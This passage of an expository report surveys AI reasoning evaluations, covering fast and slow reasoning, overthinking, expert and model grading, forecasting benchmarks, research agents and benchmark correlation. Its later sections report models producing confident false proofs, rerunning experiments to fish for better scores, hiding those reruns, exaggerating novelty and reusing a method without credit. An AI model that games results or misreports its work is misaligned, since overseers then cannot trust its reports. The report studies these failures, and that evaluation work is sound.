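Another test uses Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the missing cell of a pattern. People averaged 81% on the picture version but only about 44% on a version made of letters and symbols, while models generally did better with the symbols. The human figures for the symbols come from only nine people per answer format, but the contrast is large.

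Likewise, even if simple board games are instinctive for children, as Mishra and colleagues claim, they need not be for a model.

### Intuitive errors in early models

A language model produces each token with one pass through its network, so if it has to answer immediately, it can do very little computation beyond reading the question. If it writes out steps, it can reread them, much as a person uses a notepad. Researchers therefore often compare immediate answers to System 1 and a chain of thought to System 2, though the comparison is loose.

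In an early series of experiments, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 on 150 new problems like the bat and ball. Several hundred people each received a random selection of the same problems.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
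| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

Giving the tempting wrong answer was a sign of progress, because the smallest models mostly failed to understand the question and so rarely gave that answer.

ChatGPT usually wrote out its working without being asked. When Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give only the shortest possible answer, GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 88%. People still scored far lower, even though they were free to work the problem out. Telling GPT-3 to use algebra raised its score from 5% to 28%, but it often set up or carried out the calculation badly.

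Recognition probably explains GPT-4's quick answers. Most people get bat-and-ball problems wrong, but the same formula solves all of them: subtract the price difference from the total and halve the result to get the price of the cheaper item. If a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more, the camera costs (1.40 − 1.00)/2, or 20 cents. Adding about 30 solved examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its score on such problems from 0% to about 78%. The problems are perfectly regular and a model can get plenty of practice, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold, and the problems had become intuitive for the model.

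### Where written steps help and where they hurt

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers of models answering with and without a chain of thought. Using a chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. In the paper's own tests of 14 models, up to 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Scores on commonsense tests such as PIQA hardly improved.

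Most of these were ordinary models that researchers had prompted to think step by step. Reasoning models have since made large gains on SimpleBench's everyday questions, but they also differ from the older models in other ways.

Writing out reasoning steps makes language models less accurate on some tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tests models on six tasks that psychologists had found people do worse on when they deliberate or explain. In one, a hidden set of rules generates strings of letters, and the solver sees 15 of these strings and judges whether a new one follows the same rules. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it wrote out steps. Guessing would score 50%. On a smaller set, o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered immediately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, did slightly better with written steps.

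Another task shows how reasoning can hurt performance. The model had to learn labels for ten vehicles, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, and the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it stayed at about eight correct out of ten, presumably because it kept applying the general rule instead of remembering the exceptions. In a simpler version, explicitly telling it to match the plates removed the disadvantage, which suggests that the model could follow a good strategy while reasoning but had chosen a bad one.

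Written steps also lowered scores in recognizing faces, though for one of the six models the drop could be due to chance. They did not consistently lower scores on the other three tasks. GPT-4o's score in spotting contradictions rose from 53% to 94% on one set of sentences. Most models also got better at choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features, which people forget but a model can reread. Choosing tasks by human weaknesses thus did not always reveal models' weaknesses, but Liu and colleagues calculated that it worked much better than choosing tasks at random.

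### Chess at a glance

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far fast judgment can go in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they took positions from 10 million human games and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a network of the type used in language models to predict these estimates. In a game, the network rates each legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without searching through any sequence of replies.

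The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so memorizing positions can't explain the result.

Search still helps a great deal. The researchers also ran a tournament that included two older systems, each with and without search. Its ratings, shown below, are on a different scale from those for games against people.

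| System | Best version without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| The new network | 2299 | – |

Chess ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Leela is rated 440 points lower without search, so it would score only about 7% of the points on average against the version with search.

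The new network's intuition also comes from search, because it learned from estimates that Stockfish produced by searching ahead. A similar network, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), found a famous long king march from a game by the grandmaster Nigel Short. A move can therefore look like part of a long plan even when the player has not searched ahead.

*Thinker* (2025) tries something similar with language models. In training, the model gives a quick answer, checks it, works the problem out slowly if necessary, and then summarizes the solution. Its quick answers in mathematics were correct 26.8% of the time on average, compared with 24.8% when the researchers left out the summaries. The gain is small, but it fits the idea that practicing slow reasoning can improve fast judgment.

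### Overthinking in reasoning models

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 asked whether reasoning models' long chains of thought are wasteful or harmful on easy questions, and in most cases they are wasteful but not harmful.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, collected 422 questions that four small ordinary models had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. The 28 reasoning models they tested wrote 13.8 times as much on average, and most of the larger ones scored above 99%. Some smaller ones scored much lower, partly because of formatting errors. The 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model scored 88.6%, but only 89.0% of its responses were in the required format, so nearly all of its correctly formatted answers were right. The smallest R1-Distill model's errors were mostly wrong answers, since 97.6% of its responses were in the right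 format but only 81.5% were correct.

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, combined accuracy and length in one score. On easy questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a metre, a correct answer that uses *T* thinking tokens earns about

$$1 - \frac{T}{1000},$$

and nothing if *T* is over 1,000. A correct answer after 235 tokens therefore earns about 0.77. A separate set of hard problems has no penalty for length.

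| Model | Thinking | Easy: accuracy (%) | Easy: thinking tokens | Easy: adjusted score | Hard: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Off | 96.9 | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | On | 98.3 | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 97.4 | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 99.3 | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 |

Thinking slightly raised both models' accuracy on the easy questions, so their low adjusted scores reflect the amount of thinking rather than mistakes. The large gains on the hard problems are partly due to task selection, because Aggarwal and colleagues kept only tasks on which a small thinking model had beaten a much larger model without thinking.

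Other experiments found that reasoning lowered some scores. Haznitrama and colleagues found that turning reasoning off raised scores on the multiple-choice version of the symbol matrices, but had no consistent effect when models had to write the answer themselves. They suggest that the eight options distract a model that reasons for too long. Some models also used up their output limit before answering, which may account for part of the difference. In *BrainBench*, extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means but hurt performance on some questions about everyday physics, where the model's first answer had sometimes been right.

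*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models make more errors when they reason longer on questions about what other people believe or intend. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the errors. This is much better evidence that the length itself did harm than the correlation, which could arise because hard questions cause both long reasoning and wrong answers.

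Standard mathematics tests can miss cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. According to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks however long they reasoned, and the researchers had to design new tasks to find such cases.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found that small thinking models expressed doubt and corrected themselves far more often than ordinary ones. When one thinking model attempted the same mathematics questions repeatedly, attempts with a self-correction were 27 points more accurate than those without, while expressions of doubt made almost no difference. They also found that well-judged confidence was associated with correct answers, but the language model that labelled the responses had seen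 the correct answers, which may have influenced its labels.

### Whether to test fast judgment separately

The practical reason to test fast judgment is that long reasoning is slow and expensive. Most questions people ask are simple, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and some decisions can't wait. Some tasks, such as recognizing a face, are also hard to put into steps. The same is true of much expert judgment, which a test built around written derivations could fail to measure.

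One objection to testing intuitive reasoning separately is that only the answer matters. A patient wants the right diagnosis and doesn't care whether the doctor recognized the illness or worked it out. This objection defeats much of the case for separate tests. Test makers concerned about computation and speed can report tokens and seconds beside the ordinary score. Benchmarks should include any tasks that are hard to break into steps, but they can let the model decide how to answer.

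There are still two reasons to test intuitive reasoning separately. First, a score obtained with unlimited thinking can be misleading when a deadline or budget rules out long reasoning. Qwen3-235B's score on hard problems, for example, depends mostly on having thinking switched on. Second, researchers may want to know what a network has learned to recognize, which allowing search would have hidden in the chess experiment.

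### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would compare the same model with and without written reasoning, but the letter-string comparison uses two different models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

It would also limit everything the model writes, not only the part marked as thinking. With thinking off, Qwen3-235B still wrote about 1,500 tokens per hard problem, which is plenty of room for working. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had models skip the thinking stage and go straight to the solution. With equal token limits, skipping it generally gave better results when the limit was low, but thinking did better on single attempts at around 3,500 tokens. Solutions written without the thinking stage can still contain many steps, so this method doesn't test instant judgment.

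Researchers also have to check that the model obeyed the limit. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that models often reason even when told to answer directly. A model could also plan silently, but *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined models' internal states and found little sign of a complete plan before the writing starts. Forbidding written steps therefore probably prevents most long reasoning.

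Sprague and colleagues argue that a truly fair comparison would give chain of thought and direct answering the same computing power, for example by combining several direct answers. A 1,000-token chain of thought would then be compared with a vote among twenty 50-token answers. Time limits need similar care because a model's speed depends on its hardware. Any people in the comparison should have the same time limit.

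Access to tools should also be the same. Anyone can answer 17 × 24 quickly with a calculator, and Sprague and colleagues found that models did better on mathematics and logic when they used a solver program to work out the answer than when they wrote out the steps themselves. If a model with such a program answers quickly, the result partly reflects what the program can do.

Finally, the questions should be new, and some should break the familiar pattern. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that answers "5 cents" has given the answer to the famous version, in which the bat costs $1 more than the ball.

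## Reasoning whose answers a program cannot check

A program can score most of the alternatives to mathematics tests, just as it can score mathematics tests. GENSTRAT counts chips, ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, and a short script can check whether a plan for stacking blocks works. Researchers chose games and puzzles partly for this reason, so these tests cover more subjects but still meet the same criterion that favoured mathematics.

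The filter leaves out reasoning whose quality is a matter of judgment. Suppose a town council asks whether to close one of its two small schools. A good adviser would weigh the savings against the longer journeys and notice that the projected pupil numbers are uncertain. Two advisers could do this equally well and recommend opposite things, so their work can't be marked with an answer key. The same is true of weighing an argument or choosing a research question. Researchers have tried to grade such work with expert judges, written rubrics, forecasts that can be checked against later events, and existing practices such as peer review.

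### Expert judges

The official coordinators of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked the proofs from Google DeepMind's system the same way as the students', with up to seven points for each of the six problems. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the system earned 35 of the 42 points. The coordinators did not examine the system that produced the proofs.

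OpenAI used its own judges, three former medallists who graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score, which also came to 35, according to a company statement that Willison quotes. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that these graders had not followed the official marking guidelines, as TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports. Luong worked for a competitor, but the objection is fair, because a mark from experts means little unless others know what standard they applied.

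Expert marking can reveal differences that final answers don't show. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 400 olympiad problems with short answers and had experts mark the models' proofs for 60 others.

| Model | Short answers (%) | Basic proofs (%) | Advanced proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (olympiad version) | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |
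| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| o4-mini | 67.9 | 37.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |

The columns cover different problems, so the low scores on advanced proofs partly reflect harder questions. Difficulty less easily explains why the models' ranking changes between columns. GPT-5 was slightly behind o4-mini on short answers but 21 points ahead on basic proofs.

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same problems to test both proofs, which people grade, and short answers, which a program can check. Mathematicians wrote 77 research-level problems, and each grades the models' proofs for their own problems from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them. One problem is to find a formula that counts a certain family of graphs for every whole number *g* from 2 upwards. The follow-up questions are to give the count when *g* is 3, 8 and 10,000. A model can calculate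 those three numbers from a formula that still contains a long sum, although the problem requires a formula without one. The mathematician who wrote the problem gave such an answer two points out of three.

GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-up questions but gave complete proofs for only an estimated 49% of the problems. When models failed to find a proof, they almost never reported the failure and usually produced a convincing but incorrect proof instead.

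The main weakness of expert judging is that experts have little time. They had graded only 39 of GPT-5.4's proofs, and a software bug had cut five of those attempts short. With 39 proofs, chance alone can easily shift a score of about 50% by eight points, so GPT-5.4's three-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is very weak evidence that it writes better proofs.

### Rubrics applied by a model

A rubric is a written description of what earns marks. To save experts' time, researchers often have a language model apply it. Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade models' proofs, giving it the problem, a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its marks correlated well with the experts', but the researchers used human marks for their main results because they did not consider the automatic grader a full substitute.

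High agreement with experts can be misleading. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tests graders on a sample of proofs of which people had failed 71.5%. A grader that failed every proof without reading it would therefore agree with people 71.5% of the time. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement, and *pₑ* is the rate expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a proof. For the grader that fails everything, both are 0.715, so kappa is 0. Suppose another grader passes 28.5% of the proofs, as people do, and agrees with them 85% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.715² + 0.285², or about 0.59, so kappa is about 0.63. The second grader's raw agreement is only 13.5 points higher, even though it distinguishes good proofs from bad much better than chance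 and the first does not distinguish them at all.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, that giving a model grader a single rubric reduced errors more than complicated grading procedures did. In several cases this simple method matched or beat non-expert human graders. The report recommends using model graders to replace or assist non-experts, which is a much weaker claim than saying they can replace experts.

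Another danger is that a system learns to please its grader. A proof can have the style and structure that a grader looks for and still contain a gap. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) had both a model and human experts grade proofs, and treats any difference between their marks as a possible sign of this behaviour.

Even an accurately applied rubric can give a false impression, because its items aren't equally important. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

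In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Work like this could meet many requirements, such as running the experiment and reporting the results, and still reach a worthless conclusion.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for employees. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. They are also improving. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

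### Forecasts that events settle

Forecasting requires judgment at the time, but later events supply the answer. A forecaster gives each event a probability *p*, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared error over *n* forecasts:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose Alice gives an 80% chance that a bill will pass and a 30% chance that a minister will resign, and both things happen. Her errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, so her Brier score is their average, 0.265. She would have done slightly better by answering 50% both times, which always gives 0.25.

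The score rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q),$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30. The second term is luck that no forecaster can remove, and it varies from question to question, so comparing people who answered different questions is difficult.

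ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses market questions and dataset questions. Market questions come from prediction sites, where people bet on events or post probabilities. A program generates dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Epoch AI explains that the leaderboard adjusts Brier scores for difficulty and converts them to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

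The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* earlier reported a Brier score of 0.081 for them and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with searches for recent information. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

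A system can be statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters without being equally accurate. The test for Cassi AI's system gave a *p*-value of 0.41, so a gap as large as the observed one would be common if the two were equally accurate. The values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15, which is much weaker support for equality. In its post *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, the company Lightning Rod reports that the superforecasters still ranked first overall that month with 69.3, while its own system was fourth with 67.7.

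The comparison also relies on forecasts the superforecasters made in 2024, on different questions from those the newer systems answered. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters add that when many systems enter, one will eventually come out ahead by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the statistical point is correct.

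A more basic problem with the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price and can copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none did reliably better. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their high scores on these questions therefore don't show that either added anything to the crowd's judgment.

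Direct contests give people and AI systems the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, teams of professionals beat teams of the best AI systems in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the leads could have been luck. These results are too old to show whether AI systems had caught up by July 2026.

Forecasting tests also leave out much of what people mean by judgment. They score only the final probability, not the argument behind it. They are of little use for grading advice because if a council closes a school, for example, nobody will see what would have happened had it stayed open.

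### Peer review

Epoch AI suggests submitting AI work to law reviews and short-story competitions. AI researchers have tried this with their own field's conferences, where anonymous reviewers decide which papers to accept. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AI Scientist-v2, that had three papers reviewed for a 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's makers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

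Acceptance at a conference is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. For example, if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and only half of their choices overlap, each accepts 12 or 13 that the other rejects, which makes about 25 disagreements. Committees that picked 25 papers at random would disagree on 37 or 38, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.33.

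AI systems can also write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten such papers will be accepted.

### Giving agents a real research question

Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had people who wrote that paper, rather than anonymous reviewers, grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

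They did this with two papers written for NeurIPS 2026. One is about the structure of the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other is about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a tabular model has learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for its running costs and separate funds for experiments. It could search the web, run programs and delegate work to copies of itself.

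The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to repair a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But both sets of authors rejected the papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviews and the agents' logs suggest poor judgment about what to try and what the results meant. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent concluded that no useful signal existed after the few it tested failed. The reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Other AI models had raised many of the same problems in their reviews, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

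Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and saw most of the same failures, so the first harness is less likely to have caused them. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

Some of the failures were not matters of judgment. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a program could have checked, and the agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore. Long projects are difficult partly because agents lose track of such instructions, so whether a program can check the work doesn't fully explain the contrast with engineering.

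### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval sets an open-ended research task whose results a program can score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a human invention that neither model had seen.

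*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces a method in which a model acts as its own teacher. Besides rewarding correct answers, the method uses feedback that explains what went wrong, such as a program's error messages.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models were free to choose what to try and had a precise measure of success, yet they fell far short of the human method, so a checkable result is evidently not enough to make a research problem easy for a model.

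Checking the score was also not enough to judge the work. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would produce a better-looking result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns, and both write-ups exaggerated how new the methods were. People discovered this only by reading the code and the records.

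GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, were probably trained on the paper describing the human method, but neither matched that method's results. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several poor results. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of a research idea and carrying it out. The test covers one invention in one field, so it is weak evidence of how models would do on other research problems.

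### How much disagreement between graders matters

The usual defence of checkable tests is that human judgment is too unreliable, slow and expensive to replace them. The figures on agreement give this some support:

| Work | Graders compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level proofs, graded 0 to 3 | Mathematicians | 56.2% exact, 89.6% within one point |
| Conference papers, accept or reject | Two committees | About 75% |
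| Professional work | Human experts | 71% |
| Professional work | A model and human experts | 66% |

The first row comes from Schmitt and colleagues and the second from Kirgis and colleagues. The last two come from OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional tasks, as given in *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*. GDPval's model grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it assessed the output of strong OpenAI models. The percentages aren't comparable between rows, because chance agreement depends on the scale and on how often graders give each mark.

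Disagreement of this size makes it hard to rank models that are close together, but it matters much less when the difference is large. Mathematicians who rarely differ by more than one point can still tell a complete proof from a worthless one. Averaging several graders' marks reduces the noise but multiplies the cost.

The small number of tasks is a more serious problem. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators how likely an agent's paper was to earn at least a weak acceptance, and the median answer was 30%. If that estimate was right and the two results were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time, so the two rejections alone are almost no evidence that the collaborators were too optimistic. The detailed reviews and logs are much more informative because they show the same mistakes in different projects.

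Programs mark consistently, but they repeat any mistake in the answer key. TTT-Bench, for example, gives no credit for some winning moves. Programs also cannot detect when a model misreports how it got its result, as the models in Epoch AI's test did.

A reliable model grader would remove much of the cost, but nobody knows whether the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were reliable. The agent's own reviewer never accepted either paper, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if developers had a grader that could tell good research from bad, they could use it for reinforcement learning. Models might then improve quickly at research, as they did at mathematics, or they might only learn to produce what the grader scores highly.

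## Whether broader tests measure anything separate

Tests of strategy, planning and everyday judgment take money and effort to build, and some are much harder to score than a mathematics test. If models that do well in mathematics also do well at everything else, that effort is wasted, because one good mathematics test would predict the other results. This is the most serious objection to broader testing, and a lot of evidence supports it. Even on TTT-Bench, a model's AIME score gave a good estimate of its game score.

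### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measures agreement between benchmarks with rank correlations, which compare the order in which two tests place the same models. For *n* models, with *d* the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose two tests rank five models in the same order, except that the first and second are swapped, and so are the third and fourth. Each of those four models has moved by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

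Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This small difference is what we would expect if the objection were right.

These correlations are rough. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and two unrelated rankings of five models would have a correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates pushes correlations up. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

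### Principal components and the general factor

Correlations compare two tests at a time. To see whether one underlying dimension could account for all of them, researchers use principal component analysis. Picture each model as a dot on a chart, with its mathematics score along the bottom and its strategy score up the side. If the two scores rise together, the dots form a long, thin cloud running diagonally. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and the second is at right angles to it. With dozens of tests nobody can draw the chart, but the calculation is the same. It looks for the weighted sum of scores

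$$c = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Kx_K, \qquad \sum_k w_k^2 = 1,$$

that varies most from model to model. If that one sum captures most of the variation, a single number describes the models fairly well.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, so that researchers can compare models that were not evaluated on the same tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, reports that the first principal component of the data behind the index accounts for about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, with 0.28 for a mock version of AIME and 0.27 for SimpleBench. A model with a high general score therefore tends to do well on both.

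Most models have taken only some of the tests, so Epoch AI filled in each missing score with the average score of the five most similar models. This method is common, but it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests would have similar scores on the rest, which is close to the conclusion the analysis is meant to check. It may have made the first component look somewhat larger than it is.

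In March 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues found a stronger pattern using factor analysis, a related method that looks for hidden variables behind the scores. Across 156 models and ten standard benchmarks, a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated strongly with it.

Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether this component reflects a single mental capacity or only summarizes many overlapping abilities.

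The percentages for models also depend on which tests go into the analysis. If none of the tests involves an opponent, the analysis can't find a strategic factor, even if strategic ability is distinct. Haznitrama and colleagues' own results hint that the choice of tests matters. Scores on their picture version of Raven's matrices were almost unrelated to the average of the standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09) but closely related to scores on ARC-AGI-2 (0.87). The 0.87 comes from only six models, so the true correlation could be as low as 0.2. Their three psychological tests combined had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard benchmarks.

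### Why correlation alone cannot settle the question

Two abilities can be strongly correlated across models and still have nothing to do with each other among the models a buyer is choosing between. Suppose that developers release equal numbers of models in each of four years, *t* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that each model's scores are

$$\text{mathematics} = 10t + u, \qquad \text{strategy} = 10t + v,$$

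where *u* and *v* are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3. Both scores rise by ten points a year. Beyond that, a model's luck or skill in mathematics has no connection with its luck or skill in strategy.

The variance of *t* is 1.25, so the shared part, 10*t*, has a variance of 125. The separate parts each have a variance of 9. The correlation over all four years is therefore

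$$r = \frac{125}{125 + 9} \approx 0.93.$$

Within any one year, *t* is constant and only *u* and *v* differ between models, so the correlation is zero. The share of variance explained by the first principal component also falls within a year. For two standardized tests with correlation *r*, that share is (1 + *r*)/2, which is 97% over all years and 50%, the smallest possible, within a year.

Suppose someone wants the better of two models at strategic reasoning but has only their mathematics scores, so they pick the model with the higher one. If scores are normally distributed, this choice is right at least 98% of the time when the models come from different years, but no better than chance when they come from the same year.

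### Taking the release date out

Two studies that adjusted for release dates show that real models are less extreme than this example. Krakauer analysed 19 models' scores on five tests: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, a programming test. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and used only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell to 77%, and all ten correlations between tests stayed positive, averaging 0.71.

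Krakauer compares that average with 0.82 before the adjustment, but the 0.82 comes from a different set of eight tests. A first component that explains 90% of the variance in five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.87, so the time trend probably mattered more than the paper's comparison suggests. Among the eight tests, MATH and WinoGrande, the commonsense test, had the weakest correlation, at 0.42. That fits the idea that everyday reasoning is less closely tied to mathematics, although few recent models have WinoGrande scores.

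Krakauer also analyzed shorter periods separately, using four of the tests. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer reads the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialized, but cautions that the samples are small. The 64% figure provides no evidence, because four models with random scores on four tests would typically produce a first component that explains around 60% of the variance.

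*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a much larger set, a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. Of its 548 model configurations, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance shared by the tests. Adjusting for release date reduced this to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

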